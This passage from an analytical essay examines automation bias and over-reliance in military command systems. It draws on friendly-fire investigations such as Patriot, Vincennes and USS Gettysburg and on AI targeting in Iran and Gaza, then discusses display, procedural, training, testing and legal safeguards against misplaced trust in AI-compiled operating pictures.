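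A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, published a summary of its classified report on Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, the task force found that the batteries had too much autonomy, which probably contributed to the shootdowns, and that their crews should have had a larger part in choosing targets. It also found that the systems for telling friend from enemy performed poorly, and that the military could not combine data from Patriot's radar and other sensors.

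The last two findings limit how much a larger role for the crew could have helped. Suppose an air controller is talking to a pilot who is flying home, while a battery below sees only an object that its computer has classified as hostile. If the crew has no link to the controller, asking a soldier to confirm the target mainly adds another person who depends on the same classification. The soldier might notice something odd about the object's speed or course, but could not learn the most important fact, that the pilot is in contact with a controller.

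The task force called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never been robustly fixed, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

Patriot also worked against its intended targets. Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system* reports that it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected, and Fox News reports that it appears to have shot down all nine. Two of the eleven targets it is known to have shot down, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. As with the launcher detector, even a very accurate classifier could produce that share, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. If the batteries had observed 20,000 friendly flights (an invented number), two wrong shots would mean that the classifier identified 99.99% of them correctly.

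### The Gettysburg and its own carrier's jets

On 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The jet was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from an attack on the Houthis in Yemen, and the cruiser's crew mistook it for an incoming missile (The Washington Times, 2025). Both aviators survived. The cruiser also fired at a second jet, whose crew watched the missile fall into the sea and then landed on the carrier.

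The Gettysburg had been in the Red Sea for four days. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Houthis answered the American attack with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. So the crew had good reason to look for missiles while friendly jets were flying towards them.

USS Gettysburg had poor shared data when it fired on friendly F/A-18s. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft exchange positions, had "noticeably degraded" and had failed regularly in the preceding weeks. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* lists three faults in the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft: old replies stayed on the display, some military identification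 codes did not appear, and replies failed to match the tracks from a second network that combines radar data from several ships.

With faults like these, a jet can send the right code and still appear on the screen without a friendly label. A missing label is then weak evidence that the jet is hostile, just as a missing tracker signal is weak evidence that a truck is hostile where friendly trackers often fail. The crew could have learned this from weeks of outages. Even without the network, they could also have considered that the carrier's jets had left on a mission and would have to come back.

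In its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributes the loss more to people than to equipment. It blames too few chances for the cruiser to train with the rest of the carrier group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that nobody intervened firmly enough to stop a mistake. Officials called this and three other accidents on the same deployment preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

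The equipment faults are consistent with the Navy's explanation. When labels are missing from a display, somebody has to ask whether the approaching object could be a returning jet, and somebody on another ship has to answer quickly. But it's unclear from the published findings how much each cause contributed. Harder training wouldn't fill the gaps on the screen, but crews would still need it after the network was repaired, to prepare for the next failure. The Navy's summary doesn't attribute any part of the accident to AI.

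### AI-supported targeting in Iran and Gaza

The public record on AI in combat is much thinner. Kahn and colleagues, citing press reports, write that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively in the 2026 war with Iran. They say it automatically delivered information to senior commanders, cutting decisions from hours or days to minutes, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. These claims about speed don't include how many proposed targets were wrong, how many the staff rejected, or how long anyone spent checking them.

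Shereshevsky also relies on media reports for the role of decision-support systems in American and Israeli operations against Iran. Neither account ties a particular mistaken strike to wrong or outdated data in Maven. An inquiry that traced a strike to outdated data would still have to establish what the AI contributed. If a database listed a building as a barracks three years after it became a clinic, a staff working from a printed list with the same error could bomb it too. The software would have contributed to the strike if it had ranked the building highly, hidden the date of the record or pushed the target through too quickly for anyone to look at a new photograph.

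Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems generated recommendations for targets in Gaza, and accounts conflict over how officers approved Lavender's names. The officers may have relied on the software too much, their commanders may have knowingly accepted a high error rate, or the underlying records may have been wrong, which could have misled even careful officers. A log of each recommendation, the evidence on the officer's screen, the time he spent and his decision would help to separate these explanations. Investigators published much of this information for the Vincennes, though they could not recover what the captain and his adviser had done at their own consoles. No comparable record from Gaza or Iran is public.

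Shereshevsky thinks automation bias may not be the greatest danger. He and Yuval Shany, another legal scholar, argue that the laws of war permit armies to attack lawful targets but don't oblige them to. They also argue that armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people might identify 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system 50 in a day, which is 18,250 a year, or about 180 times as many. An army could then destroy far more of a city without breaking the law or making more mistakes per target. The total number of mistakes would still grow, because if one target in ten were wrong under either method, people would produce 10 wrong targets a year and the software 1,825.

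Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical. He leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without such systems, or would attack as many targets as their staffs could find by hand.

### Too much trust, too little, and no time

The three investigated accidents all ended with a missile fired at the wrong aircraft, but the shared picture failed in different ways:

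| Case | What the system held | What people did | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Correct altitude, speed and civilian code; a default label of "assumed enemy" | Believed spoken reports that contradicted the measurements | Neglect of good data; a mistaken label on the shared screen |
| Patriot | Friendly aircraft classified as hostile | Left too much of the choice of targets to the system | Over-reliance; bad identification; missing links to other sensors |
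| Gettysburg | An air picture with outages and missing identification | Took a returning jet for a missile | Bad data; weak checking by people |

Telling crews to trust the machine less might have helped the pilots whose aircraft Patriot misclassified, but on the Vincennes it would have encouraged the adviser to go on ignoring his console. "Algorithm aversion" doesn't describe him well either, because he never looked at the altitude and so had no reading to reject. The operator who started the F-14 report accepted a reading from his equipment too easily. Within four minutes, people in the same operations room had relied too much on one instrument and neglected another.

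More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to check. Rogers gained roughly a minute and a half by waiting while the airliner, flying at 380 knots, closed from 20 nautical miles to about 10, but his staff spent some of that time repeating the wrong altitude. In Gaza, by contrast, if the accounts of twenty-second approvals are accurate, the procedure left even a suspicious officer too little time for a proper check.

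### The cases nobody investigates

Accident reports can show how a failure happened, but they are a poor guide to how much crews should trust their systems. Suppose officers make 1,000 decisions and would be right 90% of the time on their own, while a program would be right 98% of the time. If they ignore the program, they make 100 mistakes, and most of the inquiries find that they disregarded correct advice. If they always follow it, they make 20 mistakes, and every inquiry finds that they trusted it too much. Someone who read only those 20 reports would conclude that reliance was the problem, although it had prevented 80 mistakes.

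The Gettysburg's network had been failing for weeks, and the crew presumably saw many friendly aircraft during that time without firing at them. To learn how much the outages raised the risk, investigators would need to compare days with and without outages, including days without an accident. They would also need to know how often "forceful backup" was missing on ships that had no accident.

Some of the evidence that misled Rogers had correctly pointed to a fighter eleven weeks earlier. On 18 April 1988, USS Wainwright fired at and damaged an Iranian F-4 fighter that had ignored warnings and kept closing. The previous year, an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake. The U.S. Department of Defense records that the Navy afterwards told its captains they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first, and it lists the Stark attack among the influences on Rogers. The lesson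 from that attack thus made the opposite mistake more likely, which is a risk whenever a military learns from its accidents one at a time.

The Patriot review partly avoids this problem because it counted the nine missiles as well as the friendly aircraft. It would be more informative if it also counted the friendly flights that batteries tracked and correctly left alone.

Friendly-fire losses are also easier to discover than other mistakes. A navy knows within minutes that it has shot down its own jet, and surviving pilots can testify. When a strike kills the wrong person in a city that the attacker doesn't control, the attacker may never record the error and may count the strike as a success for the software that proposed the target.

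## Which safeguards reduce misplaced reliance?

Aboard the Vincennes, the adviser who passed on the false altitude could have corrected it by reading the console in front of him. A safeguard has to get someone to make that kind of check while it can still change the decision, without making staff so suspicious that they reject good data. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides most remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence for themselves and those that help them judge how reliable the system is, by explaining its output or showing how certain it is. A headquarters can apply both kinds to its operating picture, but staff need to practise with them and someone needs to test whether they work.

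### Age, source and confidence on the map

In the first bridge example, the officer should have accepted the symbol from a clear image and checked the one from a hazy image, but the two symbols looked identical. A label such as "one drone image, hazy, 4.20 a.m., 60%" would help him judge whether a half-hour drone flight was worthwhile. DST Group's *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (2016), a report by Australian defence researchers, argues more generally that commanders have to manage risks without knowing exactly where the enemy is, so their software should show them how uncertain its information is.

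*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) reports an experiment on a common operating picture with AI-aided target recognition, in which software proposes an identity for each target. Users followed a simulated operation on a military map application, and the researchers paused it at decision points to test how well they understood the situation. One design printed the probability of each identity in a label beside the target. The other showed a dot, and users had to move the pointer over it to read the details. Users had the highest situational awareness with the label, which the researchers attribute partly to its being impossible to overlook.

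The sample was small and the researchers compared only two ways of showing uncertainty, so the result needs repeating. It is plausible, though, because people are unlikely to check a symbol they have no reason to doubt. The experiment doesn't show whether users who understand the uncertainty better also make the right decision about it.

Labels take up space and attention. Giving each of 60 symbols an age, a source and a confidence figure would add 180 items to the map. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends compact displays, such as icons and plain numbers, for simple and certain situations, and more context for complex and uncertain ones. A headquarters could therefore use plain symbols for anything that two fresh sources confirm and label the rest. However, the software would then determine which items look doubtful, and if a detector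 was confidently wrong, its worst mistakes would appear without labels.

The confidence figure can mislead because a detector's raw score is not a probability. In the earlier launcher example, 31% of flags were right in an area with 100 launchers but only about 4% in an area with 10, even though the images could score the same in both places. If the designers displayed a score of 0.9 as "90%", showing no figure would be better. To get an accurate figure, analysts have to check a sample of flags from the same area. Checking 100 flags at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours and gives an estimate accurate to within about nine percentage points. Analysts have to repeat the check when the division moves or the enemy changes its decoys.

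Showing an item's source is the main protection against circular reporting. If entries from fires, logistics and the 1st Brigade all link to the same scout's report, the night analyst can see that they rest on one observation, not three. Secrecy rules may prevent some officers from seeing where a report came from, but the software could give each original report a code number so that those officers could still tell when two entries come from the same report.

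None of these labels help when a symbol is missing, so the map also needs a layer showing when someone last looked at each area and with what sensor. An operations officer who sees that nobody has photographed the bridge since yesterday has a reason to ask about it. The layer could also create false comfort, because the detector may have missed a launcher that a drone flew over.

### When explanations help and when they only persuade

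In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised people's acceptance of correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not help people reject wrong advice. People overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

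Persuasion is still useful if the advice is usually right. If the advice is right 90% of the time and people react at the rates in the experiment, they would respond correctly in 70.9% of cases with explanations and 66.9% without. If enemy decoys reduced the software's accuracy to 20%, people would respond correctly in 45.1% of cases with explanations and 46.0% without, so the explanations would no longer help when staff most need a warning.

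The same experiment complicates an idea from the case of the false warships, that staff do better when they can see their sources separately. Giving participants separate AI advice for each type of data, instead of one combined piece of advice, made them measurably less likely to override the advice when it was wrong, possibly because several assessments from one system look like independent confirmation. Seeing the satellite image itself may protect an officer better than seeing the software's assessment of it.

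People also read explanations selectively. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely. An operations officer who already believes the enemy is withdrawing will probably skip the AI's reasoning for the same conclusion. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs get users to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. The review also found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

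An explanation is most useful when it directs the officer to something he can check without relying on the same software. If it says "Launcher, because it has eight wheels and a raised tube", he can compare it with the photograph in half a minute. "Launcher, because the enemy often hides them in quarries" may be true, but he can't check it by looking at the vehicle in the photograph. The explanation may also have little to do with how the software reached its answer. For example, if a separate detector found the object, the language model that wrote the explanation may never have received the image.

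Pfaff doubts that commanders need complete explanations. They already use tools whose workings they don't understand, and they trust them because somebody has calibrated the tools, set limits on their use and trained people to question the results. This reasoning seems right for a detector, but it is less reassuring for a language model's summary, which nobody can calibrate in the same way.

### Checking one doubtful track

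The quarry from the earlier example shows what procedural checks involve. At 5 a.m., an hour before the 1st Brigade starts crossing the river, the map shows a launcher under netting nine kilometres from the crossing site. The fires cell wants to destroy it. The division and the times are invented. In this division, every item that triggers the use of force goes through the steps below.

| Step | Time | Result |
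|---|---|---|
| The watch officer opens the track's record | 1 min | One drone photograph, 40 minutes old; the analyst wrote "possible" |
| An analyst who hasn't seen the flag judges the photograph | 3 min | "Perhaps 40% likely to be a launcher" |
| A second drone looks with a heat-sensing camera | 15 min | A warm engine |
| An assigned objector argues against the strike | 5 min, during the flight | A launcher that heavy should have left ruts; the drone finds them |
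| The named validator decides whether the evidence is good enough | 2 min | Accepts the identification |
| The watch officer records which version of the track the validator approved | 1 min | The approval covers this position and this evidence only |

The checks take 22 minutes, so the guns could fire at 5.22. They use 27 minutes of staff time. Checking all 288 flags in the earlier example the same way would take about 130 hours of staff time, or nearly eleven twelve-hour shifts. The division has enough staff to do this for strikes and for decisions that would divert a whole brigade, but not for every symbol.

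Waiting also carries a risk. If the flag has a 31% chance of being right, and a real launcher would have a 10% chance of firing within those 22 minutes, the delay has a 3% chance of exposing the brigade to a salvo. Firing at once has a 69% chance of hitting something that is not a launcher. If the drone had seen rockets being raised, the risk of waiting would be far larger, and the commander might reasonably skip the flight. During the wait, the brigade can spread out its vehicles, which does little harm if the flagged object turns out to be a tractor.

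#### An estimate before the machine's answer

Cognitive forcing is a procedure that makes people commit to their own judgement before they see the software's. The watch officer has already seen the symbol, so the division has to show the unlabelled photograph to somebody who hasn't. That person may still guess why someone woke them to look at a photograph of a quarry. Mixing in four ordinary photographs would hide the reason, but reviewing them at three minutes each would add twelve minutes.

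She looked at the same photograph as the detector, and the netting may have led both to err, so her estimate isn't a second source. The watch officer mainly learns from it that a careful person finds the image ambiguous, which the plain symbol didn't show.

#### A second source

The heat-sensing camera adds new evidence. Suppose it detects a warm engine in 90% of launchers and in 10% of the other objects the detector flags. A warm result then raises the probability of a launcher from 31% to 80%, and a cold one lowers it to 5%. But if the enemy has put heaters in its decoys, so that half of the other flagged objects are warm, a warm result raises the probability only to 45%.

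A rule that requires only "two sources" can be met by two summaries of one photograph, or by two ordinary cameras looking at the same wooden decoy. The rule should require the second source to have a different origin and preferably to use a different kind of sensor, and staff should have to record the origin and sensor type.

#### An objector, a validator and a log

If someone is assigned to object, a captain does not have to volunteer to disagree. The experiments with second opinions suggest that the objector could also talk the staff out of correct identifications. His objections may become a ritual, since everyone knows he has to make them. In this example, the division requires him to name something that would be visible if the identification were right, and requires somebody to look for it, so that the staff can check his objection.

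In their Modern War Institute account, the 101st's captains call for named validators, each answerable for one type of product. A named officer can't assume, as each of twenty people looking at a map can, that someone else has checked it. But he can become a bottleneck. At two minutes an item he can handle 30 an hour, so if the software proposes 50, he must either let a queue build up or approve items he hasn't read. The division also needs a deputy to cover for him when he is off duty.

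Version control, which the captains also want, ties the validator's approval to one state of the track. If the software later moves the symbol 300 metres or merges it with a radio report, the approval lapses and he has to look again. The single source of truth the captains recommend stops fires and logistics from planning with different versions of the bridge, but it also spreads any mistake to everybody. The log should therefore keep the original photograph and the word "possible", so that an officer who doubts the current symbol can check the evidence for it.

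### Practice with planted errors

Staff who have seen no mistakes for a month have little reason to look for any. An instructor can change that by planting errors in an exercise copy of the map. He might move one symbol, delete another and change a "possible" to a "confirmed", while leaving the true reports in the message log. At the end of the shift he shows the staff which errors they missed. Airport security services similarly insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine.

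There is little evidence on how well training against automation bias would work in a headquarters. Teaching Skitka's students about the bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss events, and nobody has shown that the cadets' caution came from their training. Kahn and colleagues point out that reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce algorithm aversion, so the two may need different remedies.

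A good exercise would include correct alerts that look odd and wrong ones that look normal, and the instructor would count how often staff reject the first kind or accept the second. Otherwise staff can do well by doubting everything. They can also learn an instructor's habits, and get better at finding the errors that instructor usually plants, such as moved bridges, but not others, such as a missing tank company. Planting errors on a live map would be more realistic but far more dangerous, since someone might act on one before the instructor could reveal it.

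### Rehearsal without the tools

The captains advise units to find out which of their tools work on a poor connection, and to rehearse planning without the others. They write that a staff unable to plan without its tools has become dependent on AI rather than adopted it. Their brigade took about 23 hours to produce an order with AI, so rehearsing a complete cycle by hand would occupy the whole staff for at least a day.

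A total failure is the easiest kind to notice, because the screens go dark and staff turn to paper maps. A feed that stops while the rest of the display keeps updating is more likely to mislead them, as the Gettysburg's crew had reason to know after weeks of network trouble. An instructor could freeze the positions of one friendly brigade, leave everything else running, and time how long the staff take to notice. They would probably learn more about the picture from an hour or two of this than from a day without it.

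### Accountability

In an experiment, Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable, but this had no significant effect. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students showed less automation bias when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

What people are held accountable for may explain part of the difference. A section chief who must justify late orders but not wrong ones has a good reason to approve the draft quickly. A commander could change this with little effort by regularly picking three approved items and asking the validator what evidence they had looked at. But if the commander punishes every error, validators may start demanding a second drone flight for every item.

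### Testing people and software together

A headquarters needs to know how many errors remain after its staff review the detector's output, which separate tests of the detector and the staff don't show. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. By that definition, a staff that accepts everything from an accurate system may get good results but does not rely on it appropriately.

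An invented test shows why the distinction matters. Three staffs each review the same 200 items on a map, of which the testers have made 20 wrong:

| | Accepts everything | Checks selectively | Doubts heavily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, out of 20 | 0 | 16 | 19 |
| Correct items rejected, out of 180 | 0 | 9 | 60 |
| All items handled correctly | 90% | 93.5% | 69.5% |

A staff that never checks anything looks nearly as good as the best staff when judged only by overall accuracy. Not checking may be sensible if the staff has no other information, but then the headquarters shouldn't count its members as a safeguard. A staff that checked everything would catch the most errors but would soon run out of drones to check with.

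A test with 20 planted errors is too small to certify a staff. A staff that caught 18 of them, or 90%, could have a true detection rate from about 68% to 99%. Even if a staff catches every error, the test needs at least 29 of them to show with 95% confidence that the staff catches at least 90%. The errors should include missing items as well as wrong ones, and the same staff should also be tested without AI to show whether it does better with it. Testers should repeat the test after several weeks of use, because the staff may become complacent.

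### Pfaff's criteria for a command system

Staff can be tested with planted errors because the right answer is known, but nobody knows in advance whether a plan will work. Pfaff argues that ordinary reliability tests suit detectors, because a person can compare a flag with the image, but are not enough for forecasts and plans. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was sound, since the best available plan can fail and a plan can succeed by coincidence. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), a shorter statement of the case, Pfaff asks armies to focus less on the model's reliability and more on how well people and machines work together under uncertainty.

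His longer study proposes 13 measures of how well a command system, including its people, fits the environment in which it operates:

| Area | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Representing the situation | Accuracy at a useful level of detail; modest demands on power and bandwidth, with few signals for the enemy to detect; ability to take in new data; detection of anomalies and trends; display of uncertainty; help with understanding |
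| Drawing inferences | How well a hypothesis explains the evidence; consistency with other knowledge; fit with the current situation; value as a guide to action |
| Producing results and adapting | Quality of the decisions; learning from feedback; ability to reconsider goals and alternatives |

The list covers things that a test of the model alone would leave out. For example, an excellent detector could need so much bandwidth that its transmissions reveal the command post. Pfaff also wants staffs to score the measures again in every planning cycle and watch the trend, which could show whether a system is getting worse as the enemy adapts.

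But Pfaff sets no pass marks, and several of the measures depend on the opinion of the people using the system. For example, officers score how well a hypothesis explains the evidence. If a language model has learned to produce hypotheses that match what officers already believe, those hypotheses may score very well. The measure of consistency with existing knowledge has a similar weakness, because a correct report of a surprise attack would contradict what everyone thought. For the quality of decisions, Pfaff draws on eight older criteria. One is the decision-maker's own confidence, which would be high in a staff with severe automation bias.

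For detecting anomalies, he suggests a standard statistic, the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of real objects that the system finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the earlier comparison of detector settings, the lower threshold had 31% precision and 90% recall, for an F1 of 0.46. The higher threshold had 78% precision and 70% recall, for an F1 of 0.74. The higher threshold has a much better F1, but an intelligence officer might well prefer the lower one because it misses fewer launchers.

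Pfaff says a system is good enough if it fits its environment better than its competitors do. That makes sense for evolution and for war, but an army can't measure the enemy's headquarters in peacetime. Testing the staff with planted errors would give a firmer standard for the items on the list that have right answers, such as whether the staff notice a stale position.

### What the rules say about automation bias

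Governments have addressed automation bias in at least two international texts. One is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision G, under which states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The provision refers to military AI in general, so it covers software that compiles a map as well as weapons. The declaration is a political commitment that no court can enforce.

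The other comes from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. Its provisional text of May 2025, also quoted by Kahn and colleagues, includes a directive to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This is broader than training, since a state could also comply by changing the display or the procedure. But the group's subject is autonomous weapons, so the text would probably not cover a picture that only informs a human commander, even if he relied on it to approve every strike.

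US policy has a similar division. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, and requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous ones allow people to exercise appropriate levels of judgement over the use of force. Decision support comes under the Pentagon's wider framework for responsible AI. According to the captains' summary for the Modern War Institute, the framework requires AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and people to be accountable for their use. Traceability supports keeping a record of the source of every item on the map, but it does not require the source to be visible when someone makes a decision.

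NATO's 2021 AI strategy has comparable principles for the alliance's use of AI in general, including accountability, traceability and "bias mitigation". The last mainly covers unintended bias in AI applications and their data, and users could still fail to check a detector that had no such bias.

These documents don't define how much understanding is sufficient, how much mitigation is possible or what level of judgement is appropriate. A headquarters could show its officers a one-hour slide presentation and claim compliance with provision G. A measurable version of the provision might require staff to catch at least 90% of planted errors in items that trigger force, while rejecting no more than 5% of correct items, within a fixed time. People could dispute the figures, and a unit might train for the test, but an inspector could check whether it had passed.

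### Precautions before an attack

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions puts a more demanding duty on people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. These duties apply whether the information comes from a scout, a paper map or an AI system.

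"Feasible" means what is practically possible in the circumstances, so the law sets no number of sources and no minimum time. In the quarry example, a drone is fifteen minutes away, the brigade won't cross for an hour and nobody has seen the launcher preparing to fire. A commander who shelled the quarry at 5 a.m. because of a plain symbol would struggle to argue that he had done everything feasible. If rockets were already rising, waiting for the drone might no longer be feasible. The duty to cancel also requires a reliable way to get new information to whoever controls the guns. If a clerk finds out at 5.21 that the netting covers a farmer's lorry, correcting the map helps only if the battery sees the correction.

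This duty covers only attacks, but a staff also makes other decisions from the picture. Sending a fuel convoy on a needless detour, or a brigade towards a broken bridge, can also get people killed. The army's own procedures have to provide the safeguards for those decisions.

Commanders are legally responsible for how they use the information reasonably available to them. A label reading "one image, 40 minutes old, possible" makes a careless strike harder to excuse, so some officers may prefer a plain symbol. Pfaff describes a related dilemma. Commanders may avoid systems they can't fully understand if armies hold them responsible for everything they should have known, but an opaque system becomes an excuse if they are responsible only for what they could have known. A log of what was on the screen, and of which checks were possible in the time available, would not remove the dilemma, but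 it would give investigators better evidence than the commander's memory.
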